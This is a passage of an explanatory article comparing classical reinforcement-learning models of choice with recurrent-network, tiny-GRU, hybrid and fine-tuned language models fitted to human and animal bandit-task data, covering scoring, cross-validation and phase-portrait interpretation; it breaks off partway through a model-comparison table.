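# Neural-network and foundation models of choice compared with classical reinforcement-learning models

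## Predicting choices one at a time, and inferring values from them

In psychology and neuroscience, a model of choice is a mathematical function that takes a person's or animal's past choices and their outcomes and returns the probability of choosing each option next. Researchers fit these models to laboratory data to work out how people and animals learn from reward, and how that learning differs between groups such as depressed patients and healthy volunteers. For decades, most of the models were short equations that researchers wrote by hand, using ideas from reinforcement learning (RL), the study of how an agent can learn which actions lead to reward. Since about 2019, researchers have also used two other kinds of model. Recurrent neural networks (RNNs) learn from the data how to carry information from one trial to the next. The more recent kind is a language model trained further on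 written transcripts of psychology experiments. Both kinds often predict choices better than the handwritten equations do, but neither usually contains a quantity that represents an option's value.

### The bandit task and the delta rule

The usual laboratory task is the bandit, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A participant sees a few options, picks one, receives a payoff and picks again, often for a hundred trials or more. She isn't told how good the options are, and in many versions they get better or worse during the task, so she has to keep checking them. In *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026) had 862 people do this in blocks of 150 trials, choosing among four pictures on each trial. Each choice earned between 1 and 100 points. The average payoff of each picture drifted independently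 of the others, and every participant faced a new payoff schedule in every block.

A classical RL model keeps one number for each option, the option value Q, and after each trial changes the number of the option just chosen:

$$Q(a) \leftarrow Q(a) + \alpha\,(r - Q(a))$$

Here *a* is the chosen option, *r* is the outcome written as a number, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The term in brackets is the prediction error, the difference between the outcome and the model's prediction. This is the delta rule, which descends from Rescorla and Wagner's 1972 model of conditioning. An option's latest outcome enters its value with weight α, the outcome before that with weight α(1 − α), the one before that with α(1 − α)², and so on. With α at 0.3, the first three weights are 0.3, 0.21 and 0.147.

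To get from values to a prediction, the model passes them through the softmax function:

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta Q(b)}}$$

The inverse temperature β sets how closely choices follow values. At β = 0 every option is equally likely, and when β is large the model almost always chooses the option with the highest value.

Suppose two options both start with a value of 0.5, with α = 0.3 and β = 4. On the first trial, the model gives each option a probability of one half. The participant picks the left option and receives a reward of 1. Its value rises to 0.5 + 0.3 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.65, while the right option stays at 0.5. Multiplying the difference of 0.15 by 4 gives 0.6, so the softmax probability that she picks left again is 1/(1 + e^−0.6), or about 0.65. (The value and the probability are both 0.65 by coincidence.) If she does pick left again and receives no reward, its value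 drops to 0.65 + 0.3 × (0 − 0.65), or about 0.46. This is below the right option's 0.5, so the model predicts that she is slightly more likely to switch than to stay.

Most researchers use more than two parameters. They often add forgetting, which lets the values of unchosen options decay towards a starting point, and perseveration, which gives a bonus to the participant's last choice regardless of whether it was rewarded. Eckstein and colleagues compared 48 combinations of such components and chose a model with six parameters.

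### The same history through a network and a language model

Like the delta rule, a recurrent network takes in the last choice and the last outcome. It also takes in its own internal state from the previous trial, which is a list of numbers. It multiplies all of these by learned weights, adds them up and squashes the sums to produce a new state. Another set of weights turns the state into one score per option, and the same softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. As Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) point out in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, classical models and networks share their inputs and outputs but differ in how they compute one from the other. A researcher specifies that the delta rule remembers a running average of payoffs for each option, whereas the network learns during training what its numbers represent, and any one of them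 may mix recent payoffs with the length of the current streak and the time since the last switch. This flexibility requires many parameters. The networks that Dezfouli, Griffiths and colleagues (2019) fitted to a two-button task in *Models that learn how humans learn* had between 190 and 1,960.

*Language models and psychological sciences* explains that a language model uses the preceding words to compute a probability for every word that could come next. To use it as a model of choice, researchers write the experiment out in sentences, starting with the instructions and then giving the key the participant pressed and the points that followed on each past trial. The text stops where the next key would appear, and the probabilities that the model gives to "D", "F", "J" and "K" there are its choice probabilities. Fine-tuning continues the model's training on many such transcripts, adjusting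 its weights so that the keys people pressed become more probable. The language model needs no separate running summary of the past, because the transcript stays in its input. Its input also includes the instructions, which a delta rule or a small recurrent network never receives.

In all these cases, the model's input after each prediction contains what the participant actually did, whatever the model predicted, so errors cannot accumulate. A model may therefore score well and still behave unlike a person in open-loop simulation, where its own choices become part of its later input.

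### Scoring a prediction

The simplest score is accuracy, measured as the hit rate: the share of trials on which the participant chose the option to which the model gave the highest probability. The hit rate ignores how high that probability was. If one model gives the option the participant chose a probability of 0.51 on every trial and another gives it 0.9, their hit rates are identical, although the second model's predictions are much more informative.

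Negative log-likelihood (NLL) distinguishes a model that gave the participant's choice a probability of 0.51 from one that gave it 0.9. For each trial, the researcher takes the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the participant's choice and flips the sign. The model's score is the average over trials, and lower is better. A probability of 0.51 scores 0.67, and 0.9 scores 0.11. In the worked example, the delta rule gave a second left choice a probability of 0.65, so that trial scores about 0.44 if the participant chose left again and about 1.04 if she switched. Guessing evenly scores 0.69 on every trial with two options and 1.39 with four. Dezfouli and colleagues reported both kinds of score but based their comparisons on NLL because it takes the certainty of a prediction into account.

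Published percentages therefore need careful reading. Eckstein and colleagues report that their recurrent network correctly predicted 68.3% of choices and their best classical model 60.6%, against a chance level of 25%. However, they calculated these percentages as the exponential of minus the average NLL, which gives the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model assigned to people's actual choices. The corresponding NLLs are roughly 0.38 and 0.50 per trial. The gap is real and large by the standards of the field, but it does not mean that people chose the network's most probable option on 68.3% of trials.

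### How good could any model be?

Interpreting a model's score requires knowing how predictable the behaviour is. Suppose the participant in the worked example really did follow the delta rule, with exactly those settings. A researcher who knew this would still know only that on the second trial she picks left with probability 0.65 and right with probability 0.35. Over many such trials, the researcher's predictions would have an NLL of 0.44 about two times in three and 1.04 the rest of the time, which averages 0.65, and a hit rate of 65%. This best attainable score is called the noise ceiling. Coin-flipping scores 0.69 on such a trial, so a gain in NLL that looks trivial may be most of the possible improvement.

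When a model fits a real participant's choices poorly, the model may be wrong or the person may be erratic, and it is hard to tell which because nobody knows the true rule. Ger, Shahar and Shahar (2024), in *Using recurrent neural network to estimate irreducible stochasticity in human choice behavior*, proposed to separate these explanations by using a flexible network as a stand-in for the unknown true model. They first tested it on simulated choosers, 100 from each of three hand-written rules. For all three, the network predicted second best, behind only the rule that had generated the choices. They then supposed that a laboratory knew only one of the rules and had to judge whether each simulated chooser followed that rule or an unknown one. Comparing the fit of the known rule with that of the network gave the right answer about 86% of the time, against 70% when a logistic regression replaced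 the network. Finally, they applied the method to 54 real people to investigate why a well-known model predicted participants with lower IQ scores less well. The network improved on the model by a similar amount for everyone. Ger and colleagues provisionally concluded that the people with lower scores chose more noisily and that the model was no more wrong about them than about the rest.

The method needs enough data for the network to learn from. Ji-An and colleagues found that networks trained on a single subject needed between 500 and 3,000 trials to outperform classical models, unless they were also trained on other subjects' data. The lead of Eckstein and colleagues' network also grew with the size of the training set. A network's score is therefore a lower bound on how predictable behaviour is. Eckstein and colleagues describe their network's score as an upper bound on prediction, which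 is a little strong because a larger dataset or a better network could still raise it.

### Held-out trials, participants and experiments

A model with a thousand parameters can fit the quirks of the choices it was trained on, so researchers compare models on held-out data. The comparison measures different things depending on which data they hold out.

The easiest test is to predict withheld trials from an animal whose other trials were used for fitting. Ji-An and colleagues divided each monkey's or mouse's record into ten stretches of consecutive trials, used nine for fitting and tuning, tested on the tenth, and rotated. A model that does well on this test can predict the rest of an individual animal's session. Predicting the choices of withheld participants is harder. Eckstein and colleagues fitted their models to 690 people, used 86 more to choose settings such as network size, and tested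 on a further 86, whose payoff schedules differed from those of the other participants. Dezfouli and colleagues had only 101 participants and left out one at a time.

When predicting new participants' choices, a recurrent network has an advantage over a delta rule fitted to the whole group, which applies one learning rate to everybody. The network can in principle infer from a participant's first few choices whether she learns quickly or slowly, and adjust its later predictions. Dezfouli and colleagues raised this possibility about their own model. They concluded that the network may predict a participant's choices by means she does not use, since she presumably does not sort people into types when she chooses. Eckstein and colleagues acknowledge that some of their network's advantage could come from identifying types of participants, though their follow-up analyses suggest that this does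 not account for the main results.

Only a model that covers many tasks can be tested by withholding a whole experiment. A delta rule fitted to a four-picture bandit cannot predict behavior in a memory test. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, which introduced the fine-tuned language model Centaur, starts from this limitation and argues that theories that each cover one domain will not add up to an account of the mind. A good score on held-out trials does not show that a model can predict held-out experiments, so the strength of a comparison between models depends on the kind of data withheld.

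### Why researchers began fitting networks to choices

In the 1980s, connectionist modellers in psychology used neural networks of a few dozen or a few hundred units to study such things as how children learn the past tense. Most of these networks, like the deep networks that followed, learned to do a task, and psychologists then asked whether they did it in a human way. Fitting a network directly to people's choices in a reward-learning task, so that it reproduces their mistakes as well as their successes, is more recent. Dezfouli and colleagues' paper of June 2019 is an early example.

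One practical complaint about hand-built models is that researchers can't easily tell when to stop adding to them. A researcher writes down a rule, finds that it fits poorly, adds a mechanism and fits again. Whatever remains unexplained could be another missing mechanism or randomness, and the usual, convenient choice is to call it randomness. If she continues, she has to think of the next mechanism herself. Ma and Peters (2020), in *A neural network walks into a lab*, added that hand-crafting brings in assumptions that may be impossible to check, and that it may not work for more complex tasks. Findings that these models fit poorly had also been accumulating. Eckstein and colleagues list several, including that a single past event can sway a choice far more than a running average would allow, and that people respond to the overall range of payoffs, which the standard rules do not easily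 capture.

In Dezfouli and colleagues' deliberately simple task, participants pressed a left or a right button for snacks in twelve blocks of 40 seconds. In each block the better button gave a snack with a probability of 0.25, 0.125 or 0.08, and the other always with 0.05. The participants were 34 people with depression, 33 with bipolar disorder and 34 healthy controls. In all three groups, the network predicted the choices of people left out of its training better than every alternative model. These included a generalised form of Q-learning (the classical model built on the delta rule), which the researchers devised after the ordinary versions failed. Many patients alternated between the buttons in runs of matching length, such as two left, two right, two left. No summary of performance had revealed this habit, and none of the hand-built models could reproduce the longer runs, which explains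 part of the network's lead.

In *Predicting human decision making in psychological tasks with recurrent neural networks*, Lin, Bouneffouf and Cecchi (2020) pooled 168,386 decisions from published Prisoner's Dilemma experiments and 617 records of the Iowa Gambling Task, in which people draw from four decks of cards that win and lose money. Dezfouli and colleagues had published a study of this kind some months earlier, though Lin and colleagues believed theirs was the first. By 2025, Ji-An and colleagues had reported that networks of one to four units often did better than classical models.

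From the start, the usual objection to modeling a person with a neural network has been that it replaces one black box with another, a point Ma and Peters repeat. Dezfouli and colleagues accepted that their network had this problem. They addressed it by feeding the network invented sequences of presses and rewards and observing how its predictions changed.

### Two things called value

How much it matters that a model is a black box depends on what the researcher wants from it. The word "value" is confusing here because it covers two different aims.

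Inferring values from choices can have two aims. One is to recover the option values that drove a participant's choices, assuming that she wants the outcomes. This is the ordinary use of the delta rule, in which the researcher sets *r* to the number of points delivered and estimates Q. The other aim is to find out what she wants. The worth of the outcome to her is then unknown, so the researcher would have to replace *r* with something like *w* × *r* and try to estimate *w* from her choices. This may not be possible, because a larger *w* and a smaller β can lead to the same predictions.

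Most experiments are designed to recover option values and simply assume what participants want. Eckstein and colleagues paid their participants £12 an hour with no bonus for performance, so points earned them no extra money. Participants still pursued points, averaging about 67 on a scale where 0 is random choice and 100 is choosing the best option on every trial. Perhaps they enjoyed a high score, or felt they should do the job they were paid for, but the fitted option values (Q) would be the same in either case.

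The snack experiment shows how predicting people's choices can differ from inferring their values. Dezfouli and colleagues asked participants to rate the chocolate and the crackers on a scale from −5 to +5. The average rating was 3.1 in the healthy group and 2.0 in the depressed group, with a wide spread among the patients (the differences between the groups were not statistically significant). The models counted every snack as 1 for everybody. Healthy and depressed participants were less likely to repeat a press that had just earned a snack than one that had earned nothing. Anyone who took that pattern as a direct sign of what people want would conclude that they disliked the snacks, even though both groups' average ratings were positive.

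Their ratings, and their more frequent presses of the better button, suggest that they did not. Probing the network showed how people could switch after a reward and still favour the better button. A reward prompted a switch, but less strongly the more rewards that button had already given, so people left the poor button more readily than the good one. Ordinary Q-learning cannot produce this pattern with any parameter settings, because a reward raises an option's value and a higher value makes the option more likely to be chosen. The generalised version could, but only by letting a higher value make an option *less* likely to be chosen, which makes it hard to say what "value" still means.

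Accurate networks arguably help both to predict choices and to infer values. Inferring wants from choices requires a correct account of how wants turn into choices, and in this experiment the network corrected part of the account that the classical rule had wrong. It can also be argued that networks hinder inference, because they combine a person's wants, habits and rhythm of button-pressing into one function without labelling any of them. A better prediction of her next press may therefore not tell a researcher what she would give up to get the reward. Lin and colleagues' work on the gambling task shows that better prediction need not reveal values. Their network predicted a player's next deck better than a standard statistical forecast did, using only the sequence of decks already chosen and no information about how much money the player had won or lost.

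## The case for very small recurrent networks

It is hard to see how a reward changes a recurrent network's next prediction when the network has dozens of units and hundreds of weights. Ji-An and colleagues made the network small enough to plot everything it carries from one trial to the next. They fitted networks of different sizes to each animal or person separately, and found that one to four units were enough for the animals. Marcelo Mattar, in UC San Diego's *How Do We Reach Decisions?*, calls these networks "small enough to be understood but powerful enough to capture complex behavior". Held-out choices can directly test whether the networks are powerful enough, but it is harder to establish that anyone understands them or that their internal states represent value.

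### One gated unit, step by step

The networks consist of gated recurrent units (GRUs), a standard component that learns how much of its old state to keep on each trial. Take a network with a single unit, whose state is one number, *h*. Before each choice, the network receives *x*, a coded description of the previous trial: the action, the outcome and, in tasks with an intermediate step, the state that the action led to. It then computes

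$$\begin{aligned} g &= \sigma(W_g x + U_g h + b_g)\\ z &= \sigma(W_z x + U_z h + b_z)\\ n &= \tanh\big(W_n x + b_n + g\,(U_n h + c_n)\big)\\ h_{\text{new}} &= (1-z)\,n + z\,h \end{aligned}$$

The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and tanh maps it to the range from −1 to 1. Training sets all the *W*, *U*, *b* and *c*. The reset gate *g* controls how much the old state contributes to *n*, a proposed new state. The update gate *z* controls how much of the old state is kept. When *z* is 1, the last trial does not change the state, and when *z* is 0, *n* replaces the old state. If *h* is 0.2, *n* is 0.9 and *z* is 0.7, the new state is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.41. Output weights and softmax then turn the state into choice probabilities, as in larger networks.

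The last of the four equations can also be written as *h* + (1 − *z*)(*n* − *h*), which has the same form as the delta rule, with 1 − *z* in place of the learning rate and *n* in place of the outcome. The learning rate in the delta rule is constant, but in a GRU both 1 − *z* and *n* depend on the last choice, the last outcome and the current state. A unit can therefore change a lot after a surprising reward and little after an expected one, and it can rise after a choice that earned nothing.

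For one-unit networks in the animal tasks, Ji-An and colleagues used a variant with a separate set of weights for every combination of choice, state and outcome, because the ordinary version predicted less well at that size. The simplest task has four such combinations with nine weights each, so a one-unit model has 36 weights before the output layer and about 40 parameters in total. The one- and two-unit networks had between 40 and 80 parameters, while the classical models typically had between 2 and 10.

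### Counting what a model remembers

Because the parameter counts are so unequal, Ji-An and colleagues compared models mainly by their number of dynamical variables, *d*. These variables change from trial to trial and hold everything the model retains about the past. Parameters stay fixed after fitting and determine how the dynamical variables change. A delta rule has *d* = 2 if its two option values are independent, and *d* = 1 if one is always the negative of the other. A perseveration term that builds up over several trials adds at least one more variable. A GRU network has as many dynamical variables as units, because its next state depends only on its current state and the new input. Some other recurrent networks carry a second, hidden list of numbers, which is partly why Ji-An and colleagues avoided them.

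Matching models on *d* gives each the same amount of memory, so the comparison shows which uses it best. It does not equalize free parameters, and Ji-An and colleagues accept that the networks have 4 to 40 times as many. They attribute the networks' better predictions to the flexibility this provides. But the networks also predicted better when *d* was not matched. In the most complex animal task, a network with four dynamical variables predicted better than the largest classical model, which had 13.

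### Tasks, animals and benchmarks

All eight datasets came from earlier experiments, and together they cover six tasks. In reversal learning, one of two actions is more likely to be rewarded (0.7 versus 0.3 for the monkeys), and these probabilities swap without warning. In the two-stage task, each action usually leads to its own state, but about one time in five it leads to the other action's state instead. The state determines the chance of reward. In the transition-reversal version, the links between actions and states also swap from time to time. The human tasks have more options, payoffs on a continuous scale, or a second choice within each state.

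| Task | Subjects | Trials | Network size that predicted best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal learning | 2 monkeys; 10 mice | 15,500; 67,009 in total | 2 units |
| Two-stage | 4 rats; 10 mice | 33,957; 133,974 in total | 2 units |
| Transition-reversal two-stage | 17 mice | 230,237 in total | 4 units |
| Three-armed reversal | 1,010 people | 160 each | 5–20 units |
| Four-armed drifting bandit | 918 people | 150 each | 5–20 units |
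| Original two-stage | 1,961 people | 200 each | 5–20 units |

The benchmarks were more than 30 classical models for the animal tasks and more than ten for the human ones. They belong to three families, which differ most clearly in how they treat a reward that follows an unlikely transition. Suppose a rat chooses left, lands in the state that right usually leads to, and gets a reward there. Model-free RL applies the delta rule directly to actions, so left becomes more attractive. Model-based RL raises the value of the state and uses the known transitions to update the value of each action, so right becomes more attractive. Bayesian models track the probability that a particular state is currently the better one, update it by Bayes' rule, and assume a small chance on every trial that the better state has switched. Many of the classical models also included forgetting, perseveration or learned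 transition probabilities.

Ji-An and colleagues scored the models with nested cross-validation, which keeps the choice of settings separate from the final test. They divided each animal's record into ten parts, each assembled from blocks of about 150 trials, and reserved one part for testing. They trained the model on eight of the other nine parts and validated it on the ninth, rotating the validation part to produce nine candidates, and scored only the best candidate on the test part. The network candidates differed in how strongly training penalised large weights, when it stopped and what random numbers it started from. The researchers rejected the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria, two common shortcuts that add a penalty for each parameter to a model's score on its training data, because the number of parameters is a poor guide to a neural network's effective flexibility.

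### How well the small networks predicted

In each of the five animal datasets, a recurrent network had the lowest negative log-likelihood. On average, two units were best in reversal learning and the two-stage task, and four were best in the transition-reversal task. Larger networks did not perform significantly better. In an October 2024 preprint, Ji-An and colleagues called the two-unit network the best model of the rats' choices. The main text of the 2025 paper does too, but a figure caption says only that it was not significantly worse than the best. The parameter counts and data requirements are the same in both versions.

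Ji-An and colleagues describe some of the gains as numerically modest and put more weight on their consistency across species and tasks. The networks also predicted the animals' choices better than ideal Bayesian observers, models that know the structure of the task and draw perfect inferences from it. The animals' choices were therefore not optimal, which matters for anyone who infers what an animal wants by assuming that it pursues rewards as efficiently as possible.

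Because a model this flexible might overfit, the researchers also fitted networks to choices simulated from known RL and Bayesian rules. The networks predicted these choices about as well as the rules that generated them, and the best network had as many units as the true rule had dynamical variables. These results make overfitting an unlikely explanation of the networks' lead, and they show that a small GRU can reproduce value learning when value learning produced the data.

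That result also supports using the size of the best network to measure the dimensionality of behaviour, which Ji-An and colleagues define as the smallest number of summaries of the past that a model needs to predict future choices as well as possible. For each animal, they estimated it as the number of units in the network that significantly outperformed all smaller ones and that no larger one improved on. The estimate was one or two for most animals in the reversal and two-stage tasks, and between one and four for the mice in the transition-reversal task. It can be too low, because a network may miss a variable the animal tracks if there are too few trials or the variable changes very slowly. It can also be too high if the true dynamics are strongly nonlinear, because the network may then need more units than the animal has variables.

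Networks fitted to people needed more units, 5 to 20, probably because the human tasks had more options and because people approach a task in more complex ways than mice do. The human estimate is less direct, because each person made only 150 to 200 choices, too few to train a network on their own. The researchers instead trained the human networks to imitate a larger network of 20 units, so the number of units a person's network needs may partly reflect the network it copied.

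### The cost in trials

Fitting a network with 40 to 80 parameters to a single subject takes 500 to 3,000 trials. With fewer trials, the network's performance dropped quickly and simpler models performed better. Animal laboratories often collect enough trials per subject, but human studies rarely do.

Ji-An and colleagues got around this with knowledge distillation, a machine-learning method in which a small model learns to copy a large one. They first trained a "teacher" network of 20 units on data from all the subjects. With each trial, the teacher also received a label for the subject, which it converted into a short list of numbers describing that individual. This let it learn what the subjects had in common while making different predictions for each. The researchers then trained a tiny "student" network for one subject, using that subject's trials as input and the teacher's probabilities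 as the target. These probabilities give the student much more information per trial than the recorded choices would. A choice shows only that the animal went left, whereas the teacher's output might put the probability of left at 0.8.

In one example mouse on the transition-reversal task, a student network outperformed the best model-free rule of the same dimensionality with 350 trials from that mouse, while a network without a teacher needed 3,000. But the teacher had also learned from 90% of the choices of the other 16 mice, which is nearly 200,000 choices based on the average number of trials per mouse. Distillation reduces the data needed from each individual when a laboratory has many individuals doing the same task.

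For the human tasks, Ji-An and colleagues scattered the test trials through each person's session. They used about three quarters of the trials for training, an eighth for validation and an eighth for testing. The model could receive the choice from a test trial as input when predicting later trials, but it was never trained to predict that choice. The researchers confirmed with simulated choices that this did not leak the answers. The main human results therefore measure how well the model predicts withheld trials from people whose other trials it trained on. Even student networks of two to four units predicted better than every classical model with the same number of dynamical variables. The researchers also ran a version with withheld participants, which they reported in their supplement.

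### Reading a phase portrait

Small networks have the further advantage that a researcher can draw them. With two actions, left and right, any model's current prediction comes down to a single number, the log-odds of choosing left:

$$L = \log\frac{P(\text{left})}{P(\text{right})}$$

At *L* = 0 the two actions are equally likely. The probability of choosing left is 77% at *L* = 1.2 and 98% at *L* = 4, and negative values favour right. In a model with one dynamical variable, *L* describes the whole state. A phase portrait plots the change in *L* after a trial against the current *L*, with a separate curve for each combination of action and outcome.

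The delta rule with mirror-image values is a good first example. With a learning rate of 0.3 and an inverse temperature of 2, rewards for left move *L* towards 4, rewards for right move it towards −4, and unrewarded choices move it towards 0. On each trial, *L* moves 30% of the way to its target. The table gives the changes at three starting points.

| Trial | Change when *L* = −4 | Change when *L* = 0 | Change when *L* = 4 |
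|---|---|---|---|
| Left, rewarded | +2.4 | +1.2 | 0 |
| Left, unrewarded | +1.2 | 0 | −1.2 |
| Right, unrewarded | +1.2 | 0 | −1.2 |
| Right, rewarded | 0 | −1.2 | −2.4 |

Each row plots as a straight line that slopes downwards, and its steepness is the learning rate. The line crosses zero at a fixed point, the preference that this kind of trial leaves unchanged. Both unrewarded rows give the same line, because without a reward this rule moves *L* towards indifference after either action. The largest changes follow surprises, such as a reward for left when the animal strongly preferred right.

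A Bayesian model, by contrast, treats an unrewarded left choice exactly like a rewarded right choice, so the four curves in its portrait collapse into two and nothing pulls *L* towards indifference. When *L* is extreme, a surprising reward changes it only a little, because the model already assigns a very high probability to one side being better and gives the contrary evidence little weight. A reader who has seen both portraits can judge where an unknown one falls between them.

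### What the portraits showed

The one-unit network fitted to one of the monkeys looked mostly like model-free RL. Unrewarded choices moved its preference towards indifference, and surprising rewards changed its preference a great deal. The network did not treat a failure on one side as a success on the other. But its curves departed from the delta rule in several ways that Ji-An and colleagues found in none of the classical models they had fitted.

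First, the curves bent, so the learning rate varied with *L*. In the table, rewarding a left choice always moves *L* 30% of the way to its fixed point. If the change at *L* = −4 were instead 1.6, when the distance to the fixed point is 8, the animal would be learning at a rate of 0.2 there and 0.3 at indifference. Ji-An and colleagues call this a state-dependent learning rate and calculate it as the change in *L* divided by the remaining distance to the fixed point. The two unrewarded curves also separated when the monkey's preference was strong, which suggests a kind of perseveration that depends on the strength of the existing preference. Finally, the fixed points for the two rewarded actions were at unequal distances from zero, so repeated rewards produced a stronger preference for one action than for the other.

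The researchers checked these patterns with targeted statistical tests and with a method they call a behaviour-feature identifier. They generated choice sequences from models that had a given feature and from models that lacked it, trained another recurrent network to tell the sequences apart, and then ran that network on the animals' real choices. For reversal learning, they compared the fitted networks with model-free RL. A match therefore shows that real behaviour resembles the networks more than it resembles model-free RL. On its own, it is weaker evidence for any single feature, because the two kinds of model differ in several ways.

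A clearer case came from two-unit networks, in which each unit drives the score of one action. Their portrait is a map with one unit's state on each axis and arrows showing where a trial moves the pair. In a delta rule, the arrows run parallel to an axis, because only the chosen action's value changes. In the monkey's network, arrows for unrewarded trials ran towards the diagonal, where the two states are equal. The value of an unrewarded action was drifting towards the value of the alternative:

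$$Q(\text{chosen}) \leftarrow Q(\text{chosen}) + \alpha_0\,\big(Q(\text{other}) - Q(\text{chosen})\big)$$

Under the drift rule, an unrewarded choice can weaken a preference but cannot reverse it. In the earlier worked example, left had a value of 0.65 and right 0.5, and one unrewarded left choice lowered left to 0.46, so the delta rule predicted a switch. With α₀ also at 0.3, the drift rule lowers left only to 0.605, so left is still preferred.

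Ji-An and colleagues tested the drift rule by adding it to a classical model. The augmented model predicted the monkeys' choices better than models whose values fade towards zero, and it nearly matched the two-unit network. An automated search for short formulas that describe the network's updates also found the same rule. These results strongly support the drift rule, because adding it let a model with a handful of parameters recover most of the network's advantage.

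For the two-stage task, which has eight combinations of action, state and outcome, Ji-An and colleagues summarised each curve as a preference setpoint. This is the fixed point for one kind of trial divided by the largest fixed point, so 1 or −1 is the strongest preference the subject reaches and 0 is indifference. When a reward follows a rare transition, model-free RL predicts a push towards one action and model-based RL predicts a push towards the other. In several rats and mice, however, the setpoint for these trials was close to 0, meaning that the reward moved the animals towards indifference. The researchers named this effect reward-induced indifference.

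Ji-An and colleagues report that none of the classical models they benchmarked, including a mixture of the two strategies, showed this effect. That counts against explaining it as the two strategies' opposing effects on choice cancelling out. The effect also tended to be stronger in animals that did the task better (a correlation of 0.62, *P* = 0.008), which would be odd for an artefact of fitting. As a further check, they trained an identifier to separate the networks from model-based RL and ran it on the real two-stage choices. The classical models listed for the rats and mice do not include one rebuilt with this effect, so the evidence for it is less complete than the evidence for drift.

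The map cannot be drawn for networks with more than two dynamical variables, so the researchers used what they call dynamical regression. For each kind of trial, they approximated the change in every preference as a weighted sum of the current preferences. Applied to people, this showed that an outcome on the three-armed task also changes preferences for the unchosen options, and that a reward on the four-armed task sometimes lowers them. In the original two-stage task, the level towards which the preference for a rewarded action drifts depends on whether the transition was common or rare. Adding each of these mechanisms to classical models improved their predictions. But the human networks examined in this way had only three or four units, while networks with 5 to 20 units predicted best, so the interpreted networks miss some of what makes people's choices predictable.

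Ji-An and colleagues also acknowledge that the GRU equations restrict what a very small network can do, and that the approach may not scale to more complex tasks. They mention alternative architectures, including disentangled networks, which are trained to keep separate quantities in separate units. In UC San Diego's release, Mattar describes the findings as strategies "that scientists have overlooked for decades", which goes somewhat further than the paper. In the paper, Ji-An and colleagues say that several of the patterns reflect established principles, such as adaptive learning rates and side biases, which earlier models of these particular tasks had left out.

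### Log-odds and value

Both axes of a phase portrait are in log-odds of choice, which depend on more than the options' values. In a plain delta rule, *L* equals the inverse temperature times the difference between the two option values, so the portrait shows rescaled value differences. If the model also includes perseveration, *L* combines value and habit. With an inverse temperature of 4, *L* = 1.2 could come from a value difference of 0.3 and no habit, or from a value difference of 0.1 and a habit equivalent to a value difference of 0.2. The network outputs only the total. The monkey whose preference settled further to one side may therefore have valued rewards there more, or may have tended to choose that side regardless of reward.

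Comparing curves can separate some of this. At a given *L*, the curves for rewarded and unrewarded left choices both include any effect of having gone left, so the gap between them comes from the outcome. But the gap is in units of log-odds, and its size depends both on how much the animal wants the reward and on how consistently it acts on its preferences. Setpoints cannot separate these two either, because they are divided by the largest fixed point, which removes the scale. Ji-An and colleagues called setpoints "reward utility" when they built them into classical models of the human tasks, but a setpoint measures the relative preference that a repeated outcome leads to, not how much the reward is worth.

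A related difficulty is that the model with the drift rule predicts better, but its Q is harder to read as expected reward. If an animal tries an option valued at 0.4 while the other stands at 0.8, and gets nothing, the rule with α₀ = 0.3 *raises* the first option's value to 0.52. This makes no sense as an estimate of how often the option gives a reward. It makes more sense if the two values record a preference between the options, which an unrewarded trial weakens.

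Ji-An and colleagues answer that the dynamics can still be compared with those of models whose contents are known. A network fitted to a simulated value learner reproduces that learner's portrait, so a similar portrait from a real animal is evidence that it learns values in a similar way. They also made this comparison for an artificial agent, a 48-unit network trained to maximize reward in a two-stage task. It earned 0.64 rewards per trial, compared with 0.5 for guessing and 0.68 for always knowing the correct action. Its portrait closely resembled that of a Bayesian model, with small distortions that depended on the exact sequence of past trials. Earlier researchers had instead concluded from summary statistics that such agents use model-based RL.

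This is a good account of how rewards change preferences, and it is more informative than a ranking of models by score. It helps recover option values as long as the researcher already assumes the subject wants the reward, but it is less useful for showing how much the subject wants it.

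## The case for hybrid models that keep explicit values

In a hybrid model, the researcher decides in advance what each part does, whereas a tiny network is easy to inspect but its units have no preassigned meaning. To build a hybrid, the researcher keeps the structure of a classical RL model and lets a neural network learn the equation inside one part. If held-out predictions improve, the old equation was too restrictive. If they don't, either the equation was adequate or the fault lies in another part, so the researcher relaxes the next assumption and tests again. This can continue until the hybrid predicts as well as an unconstrained network. Because the model keeps a readable value, Q, for every option throughout, it seems to combine a network's accuracy with interpretability.

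### A forerunner in risky choice

Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, applied this method to choices between two gambles. Their models took the payoffs and probabilities of both gambles as input and needed no memory of earlier trials. The researchers collected choices on 9,831 pairs of gambles, more than 30 times as many as the largest earlier dataset. They started from expected utility theory, in which the probability of choosing gamble A depends on its average utility:

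$$P(A) \propto \exp\Big(\eta \sum_i u(x_i)\,p_i\Big)$$

Here the *x* are the gamble's payoffs, the *p* are their probabilities, *u* converts a payoff into its subjective worth, and η sets how closely choices follow values. Theorists had proposed many shapes for *u*, but Peterson and colleagues let a network learn it. Next, they let a second network distort the probabilities, as prospect theory does. They then dropped the requirement that payoffs and probabilities be multiplied. Finally, they gave one network both gambles at once, so that the appeal of one could depend on the other.

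The learned utility curve looked much like the ones theorists had proposed, with each further gain adding less utility and losses treated differently from gains. The model with this curve predicted the majority's choice on 81.4% of problems. Adding learned probability weights raised this to 82.3%, and the network that received both gambles reached 84.8%. Letting the gambles influence each other reduced prediction error more than any other step. Peterson and colleagues then built a more readable model that blends two utility curves and two probability curves according to the pair of gambles on offer, and it reached 84.2%. The classical curves were therefore roughly right, but the assumption that people value each gamble on its own failed. The same gamble can have one value beside a safe alternative and another beside a risky one.

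### Five models of one bandit task

Eckstein and colleagues extended the method to learning, where a model must also specify what people remember. Their 862 participants completed 4,134 blocks of the four-picture bandit task, which gave 617,871 valid trials. The scores below are again geometric means, calculated for the 86 test participants, and chance is 25%.

The researchers' best hand-written model, Best RL, has two modules that exchange no information. The reward module applies the delta rule with forgetting, plus a small constant that the researchers included because the networks are also free to add one. The action module ignores points and models perseveration as a bonus or penalty for the last choice. The model adds the two modules' outputs for each picture before the softmax step.

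The next three models keep this division into reward and action modules and put artificial neural networks (hence "ANN") inside them.

| Model | What the chosen picture's new value can depend on | Score | Approximate NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best RL | Its old value and the latest payoff, by a linear rule | 60.6% | 0.50 |
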